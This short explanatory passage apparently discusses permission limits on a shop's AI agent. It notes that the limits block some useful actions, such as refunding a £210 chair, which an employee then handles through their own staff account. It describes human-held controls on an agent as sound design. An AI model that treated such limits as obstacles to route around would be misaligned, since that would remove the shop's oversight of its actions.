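The limits will still block some useful actions. But they apply only to the agent, so an employee can refund the £210 chair using their own staff account. The customer has to wait longer, but the shop can raise the limit if such cases become common.
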